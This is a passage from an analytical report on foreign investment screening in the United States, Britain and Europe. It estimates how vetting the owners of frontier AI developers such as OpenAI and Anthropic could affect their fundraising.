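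Most filing is voluntary, but some investors must file at least 30 days before they complete a deal. An investor must do so if one foreign government holds at least 49 percent of its votes and it is acquiring at least 25 percent of the votes in a sensitive business. No sovereign fund is known to have come near 25 percent of the votes in OpenAI or Anthropic. Investors, including private ones, must also file if they are acquiring a reviewable stake in a company whose critical technology would need an American export license to go to them or their main owners.

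Limited partners, who put money into a fund but leave its management to a general partner, can often avoid CFIUS review. Under eCFR's *Specific clarification for investment funds*, a foreign limited partner may sit on the fund's advisory board as long as the general partner is not foreign and the limited partner does not control the fund's decisions or receive technical information from the companies the fund invests in. A sovereign fund could therefore put $5 billion into a developer through an American venture firm, and CFIUS would have no power to review its share. This exemption preserves a lot of funding, but a fitness test that copied it would not check where the limited partner's money came from.

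### Review times and refusals

CFIUS takes up to 30 days to assess a short filing, called a declaration. A full notice gets a 45-day review, which CFIUS can follow with a 45-day investigation. If the committee then refers the deal to the president, the president has 15 more days to decide.

In practice, a difficult review lasts longer. *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that some practitioners tell companies to allow five to six months from filing to completion. If the parties are still negotiating conditions as the deadline approaches, they often withdraw the notice and refile it, which restarts the review period. Roughly a quarter of the deals in 2024 involved a refiling. For a developer spending $1 billion a month, a wait of five to six months would leave a funding gap of $5 billion to $6 billion.

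Most investors get an answer much sooner. In 2025, CFIUS cleared 67 percent of deals in the first phase, according to MLex's *CFIUS annual report says it cleared two-thirds of covered transactions* (2026). Steptoe's *Insights From the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* counts 347 deals that year, 207 of them notices and 140 declarations. But 114 of the notices, or 55 percent, went on to an investigation, according to MyChesCo's *CFIUS Handles 347 Filings as Foreign Deal Scrutiny Stays High*.

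Outright refusals are very rare. Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026) counts four presidential decisions in 2024 and 2025 combined. CFIUS handled 672 deals in those two years, so even if the president had refused all four, only 0.6 percent of deals would have been refused. CFIUS imposed conditions on 12 percent of notices in each year. Kirkland & Ellis also report that more investors withdrew and abandoned their deals, some of them because of national security objections.

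### What happened to start-up funding

The low refusal rate leaves out investors who stopped trying. Paine, in *Essays in Venture Capital and Corporate Finance*, a 2025 MIT thesis, estimates the wider effect by comparing venture capital in industries that FIRRMA affected with venture capital in industries that it did not, before and after the law. A general boom or slump in venture capital would hit both groups and so should not distort the result. The review that Paine wrote with Townsend and Xu gives the main estimates:

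| What Paine measured | Change after FIRRMA | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| American start-ups that Chinese venture firms funded | Down 39 percent | Unaffected industries |
| Start-ups that received venture funding from anyone | Down 10 percent | Unaffected industries |
| Investment in American start-ups by domestic firms that had invested alongside Chinese ones | Down 29 percent | The same firms' investments outside the United States |

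The second figure is surprisingly large. Chinese investors had taken part in only about 10 percent of funding rounds in the affected industries. If 39 percent of those rounds had disappeared without being replaced, the number of funded start-ups would have fallen by about 4 percent. The actual fall was two and a half times as large. Some American investors pulled back as well, so the share replaced by others in the funding shortfall formula was negative.

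Paine gives two main reasons. Venture firms specialize, so investors who know other industries do not easily move money into a new one. They also invest in groups, and an American firm that loses its usual partner may drop the deal. The effect was stronger among firms that had invested with Chinese partners more often.

Chinese investors had also supplied things besides money, such as access to the Chinese market. American biotechnology start-ups with Chinese backers were 22 percent more likely to register drug trials in China than those without. Losing that access made some start-ups less attractive to the remaining investors. Start-ups with Chinese backers also had more trouble raising their next round, especially if a long time had passed since the last one. New investors may have found it hard to tell whether such a company was weak or had merely lost its backer.

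The remaining money went to safer projects. Paine measured how innovative start-ups were from the text of their websites, and found that venture firms gave first-round funding to less innovative companies after FIRRMA. Biotechnology start-ups with Chinese investors suspended more drug projects or licensed more of them to other companies. This happened most where a Chinese investor had led the funding, and more often with riskier drugs than with safer ones.

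The estimates count start-ups rather than dollars, and losing ten small funding rounds may matter less than losing one large one. If some investors moved their money from affected industries to unaffected ones, the comparison counts each move twice, as a loss in one group and a gain in the other, and overstates the damage to start-ups as a whole. The estimates may also reflect the export controls that Congress tightened in August 2018, the month it passed FIRRMA, which worried companies in many of the same industries. The study is good evidence that other investors failed to fill the gap, but weaker evidence for the exact multiple of two and a half.

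### Foreign takeovers after the 2007 law

An earlier reform, the Foreign Investment and National Security Act of 2007, affected much larger companies. It gave CFIUS more power over takeovers. Before the Act, 98 percent of deals passed without a second-stage investigation, but afterwards 45 percent of reviews led to one.

Foreign takeovers then became rarer in the 61 industries that CFIUS listed as important to national security. Between 1990 and 2016, the takeover rate in these industries fell by half a percentage point relative to other industries, a drop of nearly a quarter from the overall rate of 2.1 percent. The effect was stronger for companies with more patents, which suggests that the most innovative targets lost the most bidders.

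Foreign purchases of stakes worth less than $100 million did not change. Buyers of these stakes rarely get control, and before FIRRMA they faced little risk from CFIUS. This supports the idea that investors keep buying stakes that a screening law does not cover, at least when the law clearly defines what it covers.

Domestic takeovers of the same companies did not change either, so American buyers did not replace the missing foreign ones. But a takeover pays a company's existing shareholders and need not bring the company new money. The 2007 law is therefore better evidence about whether large foreign buyers avoid a tougher review than about whether companies run short of cash.

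### The security side of the account

Paine and colleagues set the drawbacks of screening against evidence that foreign investors take knowledge back to their home countries. They describe work by Akcigit and co-authors on foreign companies' investments in American start-ups between 1976 and 2015. After such an investment, patenting in the start-up's field rose in the investor's home country, and the investing company became more likely to cite the start-up's patents. Chinese companies' investments had two to three times the average effect.

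Paine found something similar in biotechnology. Before FIRRMA, when the same Chinese investor backed an American and a Chinese start-up working on similar treatments, the two tended to advance together. Afterwards that link weakened and the Chinese start-ups fell further behind. This suggests that investors had been passing on useful knowledge and that the screening reduced how much they shared, though it doesn't prove that the law protected national security.

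Whether the benefit of screening justifies its cost depends mostly on how much lost secrets cost the country, which nobody can measure well. Akcigit and co-authors built a model in which a government can make foreign corporate investment more expensive. In the model, higher barriers were worthwhile when they assumed that lost secrets cost 2.3 percent of GDP, or about $700 billion a year today. They based that percentage on historical American spending on nuclear deterrence. When they assumed smaller losses, lowering the barriers was better.

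Kateeva, a Californian maker of equipment for printing display screens, raised $88 million in 2016, when American venture firms had lost interest in such an expensive business. Chinese investors, including two large display manufacturers, led the round. Kateeva's engineers later began to leave, and its manufacturing and intellectual property appeared to move to China. Blocking the Chinese money might have kept the technology in America, or it might have made the company fail sooner.

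### From start-up rounds to rounds of tens of billions

Several mechanisms behind Paine's results are weaker for OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors hardly need a Chinese venture firm's opinion to learn that these companies exist or what they sell. Anthropic can also sell shares to the public, as it did in November, whereas a small biotechnology company may have only two or three firms willing to lead its next round.

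FIRRMA has also been in force throughout Anthropic's existence and during all of OpenAI's largest rounds. SoftBank and the Gulf and Singaporean funds invested tens of billions of dollars in the two companies while CFIUS had the power to review any stake that came with a board seat or access to technical information. Screening of this kind can therefore coexist with very large funding rounds. CFIUS keeps its reviews confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many of these investors filed and how many gave up rights to avoid filing.

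The start-up results allow a rough estimate of how much a new law might have reduced Anthropic's $65 billion round in May 2026. If state funds had supplied 5 percent of the round and the law had deterred 39 percent of that money, the direct loss would have been about $1.3 billion. If the damage had spread to other investors as it did among start-ups, the total would have been a little over $3 billion, or 5 percent of the round. Anthropic would have noticed the loss but could easily have absorbed it.

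OpenAI's November round looks more fragile. Suppose the Emirati group had supplied $5 billion of the $15 billion that OpenAI had reportedly raised by the middle of the month. If screening deterred 39 percent of that $5 billion, OpenAI would lose about $2 billion, and the same multiplier would raise the loss to about $5 billion, a third of the money raised. The multiplier probably overstates the effect for such a famous company. Even so, a developer whose investors are already hesitating resembles Paine's start-ups more than a developer with a long queue of investors does.

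The comparison with start-ups is closest for new AI developers. A young company with a single large backer, like Anthropic with FTX in 2022, has few substitutes for that backer and depends heavily on what other investors think of it. A vetting law that applied only above a certain level of development spending would exempt most such companies.

FIRRMA also provides no direct evidence about vetting the American cloud and chip companies that supply so much of the industry's capital. Like the Chinese biotechnology investors, these companies bring something that other investors can't easily provide. The Chinese investors offered start-ups access to the Chinese market, and the cloud and chip companies offer AI developers computing power. If vetting drove away a cloud company and its capacity went to a rival developer, another investor's cash might not make up for the loss.

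### The Known Investor Program

The Treasury Department, which chairs CFIUS, wants to shorten reviews by learning about frequent investors before they file. It announced the Known Investor Program in May 2025, after a presidential memorandum in February called for a fast track for investors from allied countries. CFIUS says it has asked some of its most frequent filers to complete a confidential questionnaire in a pilot. The Treasury published the program's planned conditions in the Federal Register (2026) on February 9 and took comments until March 18.

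An investor would need to have filed at least three deals with CFIUS in the past three years, and CFIUS would need to have cleared at least one or ended its assessment of a declaration without a decision. The investor would also need to expect to file again within twelve months. Neither the investor nor its parent could have received a CFIUS notice in the previous five years for false statements or for breaking the terms of an approval.

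The remaining conditions mostly concern adversary countries, which Sidley's *U.S. Treasury Publishes Its Proposal for a “Fast Track” CFIUS Known Investor* (2026) lists as China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. The main limits are these:

| Link to an adversary country | Limit |
|---|---|
| Headquarters of the investor or its parent | None allowed there |
| Stake in the investor held by an adversary government | 10 percent, with no right to appoint a director |
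| Stake held by a company based there or by one of its citizens | 25 percent |
| Directors and officers who are citizens of, or mainly based in, such a country | None |
| Employees based there | Half |

Some of these conditions could exclude investors that no one considers hostile. A European fund would not qualify if one of its senior vice presidents were a Chinese citizen. An investor would also be excluded if it knowingly used equipment from Huawei or any other company on the American government's Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies it names. The equipment condition could be a problem for investors in countries where Huawei supplies much of the telecommunications equipment.

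Investors that meet the conditions would then have to complete the questionnaire. They would name everyone who holds more than 5 percent of the investor, give biographical details of directors and officers, and list every fund they had used to invest in American businesses in the past five years. CFIUS would also ask about their debts, their limited partners and how often they had used veto rights in American companies. One question covers how an investor's board representatives share a company's information with colleagues, which would be very useful in vetting a fund that owns stakes in competing AI developers.

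Investors would get no promised deadline in return. Sidley's lawyers note that the proposal does not commit CFIUS to a shorter or narrower review, or even to fewer questions. The law firm Freshfields concluded that the program "Needs a Major Rethink", partly because its benefit to investors was unclear. CSIS adds that investors with a good CFIUS record might gain little from the extra paperwork.

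The fast-track program had not opened by the autumn of 2026. *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported on September 2 that the Treasury expected to launch it in 2027. There is no evidence yet on whether it speeds up reviews or draws in more investment.

### Could one approval replace vetting each deal?

Approving an investor once can replace only part of CFIUS's review of later deals. CSIS explains that the committee judges the threat from the investor, the vulnerability of the American business, and the harm the two could cause together. Information about the investor can carry over from one deal to the next, but the other two judgments depend on the company and on the rights that come with the stake. A pension fund that is harmless as the owner of a shopping center might still raise questions if it had a board observer's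 seat at a company that builds AI models.

A law that covered only frontier AI developers could rely more heavily on a single approval. The companies would be few and similar, so the authority could assess their sensitivity once. A fit-and-proper test also mainly assesses the owner, who is the same whether the shares are in OpenAI or Anthropic. The Federal Reserve approved Mitsubishi UFJ in a week partly because it already knew the company.

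Approving an investor once for several purchases could save substantial time. MGX, GIC and QIA all bought into Anthropic's rounds of February and May 2026. If each purchase had needed a review lasting five to six months, the reviews for the February round would still have been under way when the May round closed. An approval valid for, say, three years and up to 10 percent of any developer would have covered an investor's purchases in both rounds.

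Such an approval would need limits, because the same investor's later deals can raise new concerns. SoftBank borrowed heavily for its 2026 investment in OpenAI, so an approval from 2024 would have been based on older information about its debts. An investor might also sign a large supply contract with a developer or buy stakes in several rivals. The authority could require a new filing for these changes but not for ordinary purchases.

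The condition on past filings would be a poor one to copy. It suits CFIUS, which wants to save time on investors that file often, but it would let established funds invest in AI companies faster than newcomers could, and a developer trying to replace a lost investor quickly may need a newcomer. Letting any investor apply before it has a deal would avoid this, though the authority would spend some time vetting investors who never buy anything.

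## Screening in the United Kingdom and Europe and its effect on investment

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 comes closer than any other law in force to vetting the owners of AI companies, because it covers domestic as well as foreign buyers. But ministers, like CFIUS, look for threats to national security and do not apply a fit-and-proper test.

### What the British Act covers

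An investor must notify the UK government before its stake in a company in one of 17 sensitive areas rises above 25 percent of the shares or votes, and again before it passes 50 percent or reaches 75 percent. White & Case's *UK FDI* explains that the parties cannot close such a deal until the government clears it. If they close it anyway, the deal is legally void.

Ministers can also "call in" a deal, opening a full national security review, even if nobody had to notify the government of it. This power extends to smaller stakes that give an investor material influence over a company's policy, the same standard the CMA applied to Microsoft and OpenAI. The law firm Bristows counts six deals that the government called in without a notification in the year to March 2026.

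The 25 percent threshold is high for an AI developer. If OpenAI and Anthropic were British, Microsoft's stake of roughly 27 percent in OpenAI in 2025 would have required notifying the government. SoftBank, Amazon, Google, NVIDIA and the sovereign funds could have invested what they did without notifying it, unless ministers called in one of the deals. The Act's effect on British companies is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a law with a threshold of 5 or 10 percent.

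The Act's definition of AI depends on what a company uses the technology for. The 2021 regulations apply to companies that research AI, or make products that use it, for any of three purposes: identifying or tracking objects, people or events; advanced robotics; or cyber security. A developer of general-purpose models probably qualifies, since its models can do at least some of this work, but the definition also covers many ordinary software companies.

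The UK government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), published in March after a public consultation, sets out plans to narrow the investment screening rules on AI to companies that create or modify AI systems themselves. Companies that license somebody else's AI for routine business would no longer be covered. In the 25 consultation responses on AI, some respondents asked for a threshold based on computing power, and others wanted the rules on testing AI to focus on sensitive work such as safety tests of frontier models. The government agreed to reconsider the testing rules but did not commit to a computing threshold.

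The new definition would clearly cover a frontier AI developer, whatever its customers do with the models. It had not taken effect by late September 2026, when *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, described the changes as still awaiting legislation. The changes may not reduce the paperwork much, since Taylor Wessing (2026) reports a government estimate that the proposals for all sectors together would lead to between 10 fewer and 35 more notifications a year.

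### How often ministers intervene

The government publishes annual figures, which the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026) summarises for the year to March 2026. With Bristows' count of call-ins, they come to this:

| Stage | Deals |
|---|---|
| Notifications received | 1,324 |
| Notifications reviewed | 1,220 |
| Cleared without a full review | 1,166 |
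| Called in after a notification | 54 |
| Called in without a notification | 6 |
| Allowed with conditions | 8 |
| Blocked | 1 |

Ministers blocked or imposed conditions on nine deals, down from 17 the year before. Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026) suggests the drop may be a sign that the government is becoming more selective. The only deal they blocked was a Chinese-backed purchase of assets from the materials company Versarien. The nine deals were equal to less than 1 percent of the notifications ministers reviewed, whereas CFIUS imposed conditions on 12 percent of notices.

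These figures mostly cover industries other than AI. Defence accounted for 47 percent of the full reviews, and the Cabinet Office's summary gives no separate count for AI.

The government reviews British investors as well as foreign ones. According to RUSI, 52 percent of the deals called in involved a buyer associated with the United Kingdom, 30 percent one associated with China and 23 percent one associated with the United States (some deals had several buyers). Notifications rose by 16 percent in a year, so the Act has not caused an obvious collapse in deals. It may still deter some investors, since the rise could be due to more defence deals or more cautious lawyers.

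Most investors wait about two months for a decision. The government takes an average of 11 working days to accept a filing, according to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026), and then has 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in for a full review. It met that deadline every time in the latest year. Paul, Weiss' *UK National Security and Investment Act 2025-26 Annual Report Published* puts a full review at three and a half to four months, but also gives a figure of about 110 working days, which is closer to five months. Officials are also making more requests for information, which pause the time limit.

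British AI companies have raised large sums since the Act took effect in January 2022. Wayve, a London company that develops self-driving software, raised just over $1 billion in May 2024 in a round led by SoftBank, with NVIDIA and Microsoft among the investors. As with the large American rounds under CFIUS, nobody can tell whether Wayve would have raised more without the Act. Investors who each took 25 percent or less would not have had to notify anyone.

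### Rules in the European Union

The European Union's 2019 screening regulation set common procedures but left each country to decide whether to screen foreign investors. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed on a replacement that would require every member state to screen foreign investments in a common list of sensitive sectors, including AI. National governments would still decide whether to approve each deal.

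Many European countries had introduced screening by then, one sector at a time and in different years. Economists can use those differences to estimate how much investment the laws deterred.

### Fewer acquisitions, but not clearly less money

In *Mild Deglobalization*, Eichenauer and Wang (2024) compared the number of foreign acquisitions, both partial and full, in 43 countries between 2007 and 2022. Over that period, the number of country-sector pairs with screening rose from 46 to 396, out of a possible 1,505.

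They used a method called triple difference. Like Paine, they compared industries before and after a law, but they also compared countries. Suppose Germany begins to screen robotics companies, and foreign purchases of them fall by 20 percent. Some of that fall may be due to a weak German economy that year, so the researchers subtract the change in German sectors without screening. If purchases in those sectors fell by 5 percent, 15 points of the fall remain.

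Investors may also have lost interest in robotics everywhere. Suppose that in countries without screening, purchases fell by 9 percent in robotics and by 5 percent in other sectors. Robotics then fell by 4 points more than other sectors for reasons unrelated to screening. Subtracting those 4 points from the 15 leaves 11 points as the estimated effect of Germany's law.

The method can still go wrong if something else happened to German robotics alone at the same time. For example, a controversial takeover might frighten investors and prompt the government to start screening. Eichenauer and Wang checked whether investment in the sectors that governments later screened was already diverging from investment in other sectors, and found no sign of it. That result makes the comparison more credible but can't rule out a shock in the same year that a law took effect.

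The study's main estimates range from a fall of 11.7 percent to one of 16.0 percent in the number of acquisitions, or 20 to 27 deals per country on average. The low estimate covers all 43 countries, and the high one covers only European countries that screened at least one sector. Given its margin of error, the low estimate is compatible with a fall of anywhere from about 1 to 21 percent.

The average hides large differences between types of deal. The percentages below follow from the study's coefficients:

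| Type of acquisition | All 43 countries | European countries |
|---|---|---|
| Stake below 50 percent | Down 27 percent | Down 35 percent |
| Stake of at least 50 percent but less than the whole company | Up 19 percent | Up 32 percent |
| Whole company | No clear change | No clear change |
| Any stake, with an American investor | Down 18 percent | Down 25 percent |
| Any stake, with a foreign state or state-owned company | Down 26 percent | Down 32 percent |

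Almost all investors in AI developers buy minority stakes, so the fall in such deals could hurt the developers' fundraising. But Eichenauer and Wang attribute the fall to the cost of getting approval, which is about the same for every deal and so takes up a larger share of a small one. If they are right, the finding has little bearing on SoftBank's $30 billion investment in OpenAI, even though SoftBank owns only 13 percent of the company.

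The total value of acquisitions did not clearly change either. The average deal became larger, as one would expect if the laws mainly stopped small deals. This is reassuring for a developer's fundraising, but the estimate of total value is rough. It is compatible with a 12 percent fall, and the researchers filled in many missing prices with the median for similar deals.

Investors from inside Europe, whom most of these laws exempt, did not make more acquisitions after screening began, which suggests they were not replacing the non-European investors who stayed away. Paine and colleagues likewise found that American investors did not fill the gap left by Chinese ones, and the European result makes that finding less likely to be peculiar to the United States.

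Part of the European fall may be investment that moved to another country. An investor who wants a return from robotics can buy a Swiss company instead of a German one, and that purchase appears in the study as a loss for Germany. Investors in frontier AI have fewer alternatives. A fund that wants to own part of Anthropic can't buy something very similar in a country without vetting, so it has more reason to accept a review.

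### The larger fall in venture capital

Start-ups depend more on new investment than the average acquired company does, and screening seems to have affected them more. *Investment Screening and Venture Capital* (Eichenauer, Köppl and Köppl-Turyna, 2025) applies the triple-difference method to foreign venture investments in European companies and estimates that screening reduced the number of deals in the affected sectors by about 21 percent. Foreign investors made about 7,200 deals in those sectors and, by the paper's estimate, would have made roughly 2,000 more without screening.

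| Venture deals | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| All cross-border deals | Down 21 percent |
| Angel and seed rounds | No clear change |
| Series A and later | Down 37 percent |
| With at least one financial investor | Down 19 percent |
| With investors from OECD countries only | Down 18 percent |
| With at least one investor from outside the OECD | Down 59 percent |

The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, does not include Singapore, Qatar or the United Arab Emirates, so GIC, QIA and MGX would all fall in the last row. That row's figure is the most worrying in either study for a developer that relies on sovereign funds. But it is based on few deals, and its margin of error runs from about 5 percent to 82 percent. Most of the investors in those deals were also much smaller than a sovereign fund with $100 billion to spend.

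The late-stage category begins at Series A, so it would include all the recent rounds of OpenAI and Anthropic, and almost any round after a start-up's first outside money. Eichenauer and colleagues give two reasons for the larger effect on late-stage rounds. European start-ups depend more on foreign money as their rounds get bigger, because local venture funds are small. Late-stage investors are also closer to selling, often to a foreign company, and a screening law can reduce the number of possible buyers. An American developer has deeper capital markets at home, and Anthropic's investors can now sell their shares on a stock exchange.

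The researchers expected financial investors, who mainly want a return, to react more than strategic investors, who want a particular technology and can't easily find it elsewhere. The evidence fits that expectation, but the data include too few deals with strategic investors for a reliable comparison. The study classes sovereign funds, pension funds and private equity firms as financial investors, and corporate investors and software companies as strategic ones. A fall in "financial" deals could therefore include lost deals with investors who wanted influence.

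Eichenauer and colleagues, like Paine, counted deals. The average deal grew after screening began, so the total value of investment probably fell by a smaller percentage than the number of deals. They could not tell whether investors from inside the European Union replaced any of the lost money, though they doubt that European capital markets are large enough.

Neither study is much of a guide to the British Act. Eichenauer and colleagues excluded data from 2020 onward because the pandemic disrupted venture investment, and the Act did not take effect until 2022. Eichenauer and Wang's data end after the Act's first year. Both studies' results for Britain therefore mostly reflect older and narrower rules.

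### How uncertainty deters investors who would be approved

European governments blocked very few deals during these years. In 2020, investors in a group of EU countries submitted almost 1,800 deals. Officials formally screened 21 percent of them and prohibited 2 percent of those, or about seven deals. That is too few to explain a fall of 20 deals or more in the average country. Both studies conclude that most of the missing investors stayed away because of the cost and uncertainty of applying.

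Many companies apparently could not tell whether the law applied to them. In 2020, investors submitted more than 1,400 deals that turned out to need no formal screening, according to Eichenauer and Wang. Eichenauer and colleagues also describe the case of Playbrush, a Viennese maker of electronic toothbrushes for children, which went through investment screening when the Japanese company Sunstar bought it in 2021.

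Uncertainty about approval can deter an investor whom the authority would have approved. Suppose a fund expects to earn $500,000 more from a German start-up than from its next-best option, and applying for approval would cost $300,000 in legal fees and staff time. With a 99 percent chance of approval, applying would gain the fund $195,000 on average. But governments publish little about their decisions, so the fund may guess that its chance is only 50 percent. By that estimate, applying would lose it $50,000 on average, so it would invest elsewhere.

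The example also shows why investors with good alternatives leave first. If the fund expected to earn $5 million more from the German company than from any other investment, it would apply even if it thought its chance of approval was only 10 percent.

The small number of prohibitions does not prove that uncertainty was responsible. A screening law that scares off hostile investors, as governments intend, will also have few deals to block. Neither study can separate this intended deterrence from the accidental kind. Eichenauer and Wang point out that minority stakes fell while majority stakes rose, which they think intended deterrence would not cause. That argument is not very strong, because an investor who wants a company's secrets may prefer a small stake that attracts less attention. The fall in American investment is better evidence of accidental deterrence, because European governments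 had little reason to scare off American investors.

The timing also suggests that uncertainty deterred investors. In Eichenauer and Wang's data, acquisitions fell in the year screening began and the year after, but the effect was no longer clear after that. Hostile investors would have the same reason to stay away in the fifth year as in the first, whereas honest ones can learn from experience that the authority approves nearly everyone. The lost deals did not come back later, so investors seem to have cancelled rather than postponed them. However, the estimates for later years are less precise, and a smaller effect may have continued.

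If the effect does fade, a new vetting law for AI developers would do most of its damage in the first two years, mainly to developers that had to raise money then. The legislature could limit that damage by announcing the rules well before they apply.

Investors in Britain seem to have become more familiar with the Act. In the government's 2025 consultation, 78 percent of respondents said they understood what made a full review more likely, up from 63 percent in 2023. Only 36 people or organisations answered those questions, and law firms made up the largest group, so the result reflects the understanding of advisers more than that of investors deciding whether to apply.

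Some uncertainty will remain however long a law has been in force, because governments change their minds about what is sensitive. RUSI expects British ministers to want control over different companies and technologies as the country's idea of sovereignty changes. Friendly buyers can also face unexpected conditions. In 2025 the government required the buyer of Oxford Nanoscience, a British technology company, to keep manufacturing in the United Kingdom. An investor in an AI developer might worry about a similar order to keep models or computing capacity in the country. For an investment of $10 billion, that worry would matter far more than the legal fees.

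## Which investors would be deterred, and what a safe harbor could save

The European averages are a poor guide to what vetting would cost frontier AI developers, which get much of their money from a few very large investors. Bank recapitalization is closer in scale, but it differs from AI fundraising in ways that matter here.

### How far the bank comparison goes

| | Large American banks, 2008 to 2010 | OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, 2026 |
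|---|---|---|
| Money raised | More than $200 billion of common equity, by 19 companies in a year | About $435 billion, by three companies |
| Deadline | Six months from the stress test results | None in law, but Anthropic owes $70.7 billion within twelve months |
| Reason for the need | Replacing capital that losses had destroyed | Paying for computing power before the revenue arrives |
| Investor demand | Weak until May 2009, then strong | Strong for Anthropic, weaker for OpenAI by the autumn |
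| Main suppliers | Dispersed public shareholders | Three companies for OpenAI's March round, mostly the public for the two listings |
| Government backing | $216 billion of preferred stock and a promise of more | No comparable promise |

The AI total includes SpaceX because it had recently merged with the developer xAI when it listed in June (Ruwitch, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*, 2026). The sale reached $85.7 billion with the underwriters' extra shares (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion*, 2026). Some of that money is for rockets, as the headline of The Business Times' *SpaceX seeks US$75 billion in record IPO to fund AI, launch* (2026) indicates.

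The comparison between banks and AI developers is strongest on investor demand. Banks struggled to raise money while investors feared losses, and recovered without any change in the control rules. OpenAI missed its autumn target even though no law required vetting of its owners. In both industries, demand for the shares seems to have mattered more than the rules about owning them. Large investors in both also accepted stakes with few or no votes when they had a reason to.

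The comparison with banks fails on government backing. If the control rules had kept private money away from the largest banks in early 2009, the Treasury would have covered the gap, whereas a developer would have to cut its spending. A developer does have more room to cut, because it can train a smaller model or order fewer chips, while a bank that runs short of capital can be closed by its supervisors. But each computing contract that requires payment whether or not the developer uses the capacity reduces that room.

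Developers also raise money far more often than banks, because they spend what they raise, while a bank can stop once it has restored its capital. Anthropic raised new equity in February, May and November 2026. A rule that required approval for each purchase would therefore burden a developer more than a bank, and an approval that covered several rounds would help a developer more.

The investors differ too. The Federal Reserve's limits on business dealings mattered little to private equity firms, which had little business with the banks they bought into, but would be the main issue for Amazon or NVIDIA.

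### Cloud and chip companies

An authority would learn little by checking whether Amazon can afford its shares or where its money comes from, because the large cloud and chip companies publish audited accounts. They would easily pass that part of a fit-and-proper test, and a law that required nothing more would deter almost none of their investment.

That money is a large part of the total. According to figures in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026), Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA paid or promised Anthropic up to $80 billion between late 2025 and June 2026, half of it from Google. Much of it depended on milestones.

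The harder questions for an authority concern contracts. Anthropic depends on the cloud companies for sales as well as computing power. About 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through their marketplaces, up from 11 percent in 2023 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). The cloud companies keep a fee on those sales and can see Anthropic's prices on their platforms. Anthropic says in its prospectus that the resulting conflicts of interest are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". If a supervisor applied the Federal Reserve's 5 percent limit on business dealings, Anthropic would probably exceed it on both revenue and expenses.

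A cloud company's reaction to questions about its contracts would depend on what it has already invested. Amazon holds notes that it can convert into Anthropic shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), and the shares sold for $83 in November. Lichtenberg calculates that the unconverted notes would bring Amazon another $128 billion of stock. Amazon would accept a lot of paperwork to get that stock. A cloud company buying its first shares at full price would have less reason to put up with a regulator who might rewrite its supply contract.

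Other investors can replace these companies' cash, as the public demand for Anthropic's shares suggests. The bigger fear is that a cloud company that cannot own shares will supply its computing power to other customers instead. SpaceX's deal with Anthropic is some evidence against this. SpaceX was not among the suppliers that bought shares in November, yet it agreed to supply Anthropic with computing power for $1.25 billion a month, according to SiliconANGLE. That is about $15 billion a year, close to the average minimum that Anthropic owes Google. Selling computing power is profitable in itself, so most suppliers would probably keep doing it, though they might give priority to developers they partly own.

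A chip company can also stay involved by lending. When it buys a developer's shares, it partly finances its own sales, since the developer spends much of the money on chips, and a loan can have the same effect. Broadcom has promised to finance the rent on Anthropic's equipment, and it also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares in November, according to Zinner. If vetting deterred chip companies from buying shares, they would probably lend some of the money instead.

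### SoftBank and the sovereign funds

SoftBank would give a vetting authority the most work because of its debts. Its willingness to wait in 2025 suggests that a review alone would not drive it away, but a limit on its borrowing might lead it to invest less. If the authority had allowed only $21 billion of SoftBank's $30 billion purchase in 2026, OpenAI would have had to raise the other $9 billion elsewhere.

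SoftBank would be difficult to replace because it borrows money and invests it as equity. The banks and bondholders that financed its purchase of OpenAI shares receive interest and have a claim on SoftBank, which has many other assets. Few of them would have bought the shares themselves. OpenAI could have tried to borrow from them directly, but it would then have owed interest, which it does not owe on the money SoftBank paid for shares.

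An authority would ask sovereign funds different questions: who in the government directs the fund, which rival developers it owns, and what its staff may share with each other. GIC and Temasek would probably answer, and the Gulf funds might too, since all of them invested while CFIUS had the power to ask similar questions. The European estimate for investors from outside the OECD suggests that vetting does deter them, but it is too imprecise to rely on heavily.

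Anthropic could easily have replaced the sovereign funds in 2026. Fortune (2026) describes demand for its $65 billion May round as relentless. The large investors in that round included Blackstone, Fidelity, T. Rowe Price and Baillie Gifford as well as the Singaporean funds, according to Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation*. Asset managers of that size could have bought the state funds' share. Fortune also notes reports that OpenAI's existing shares were less sought after, which fits the trouble OpenAI had in the autumn, when Emirati investors were reportedly its largest backers. I estimate that vetting sovereign funds would cost a popular developer close to nothing, but could cost one struggling to fill a round several billion dollars.

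### Venture funds, index funds and individuals

Venture and hedge funds would mostly stay below any threshold in the largest rounds. OpenAI's November investors included Coatue, T. Rowe Price, Sequoia, Founders Fund and Andreessen Horowitz, according to *消息称 OpenAI 完成 110 亿美元首期新融资，估值 1.25 万亿美元* (杨, 2026). Even if those five had split the whole $15 billion equally, each would have bought about 0.24 percent of the company.

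The rule on acting in concert could still apply to them. Investors in a private company usually sign a common agreement on information, future purchases and sometimes the election of directors. If an authority treated all the signatories as a single owner, a fund holding a quarter of a percent might have to file with the rest. A fund with a board seat would have to file under most definitions of influence, as Spark Capital might have had to in 2023. Venture firms would also have to name their own backers, and some would rather give up the seat.

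Young developers depend on these funds much more, and the American start-up results suggest that other investors would be slow to replace them.

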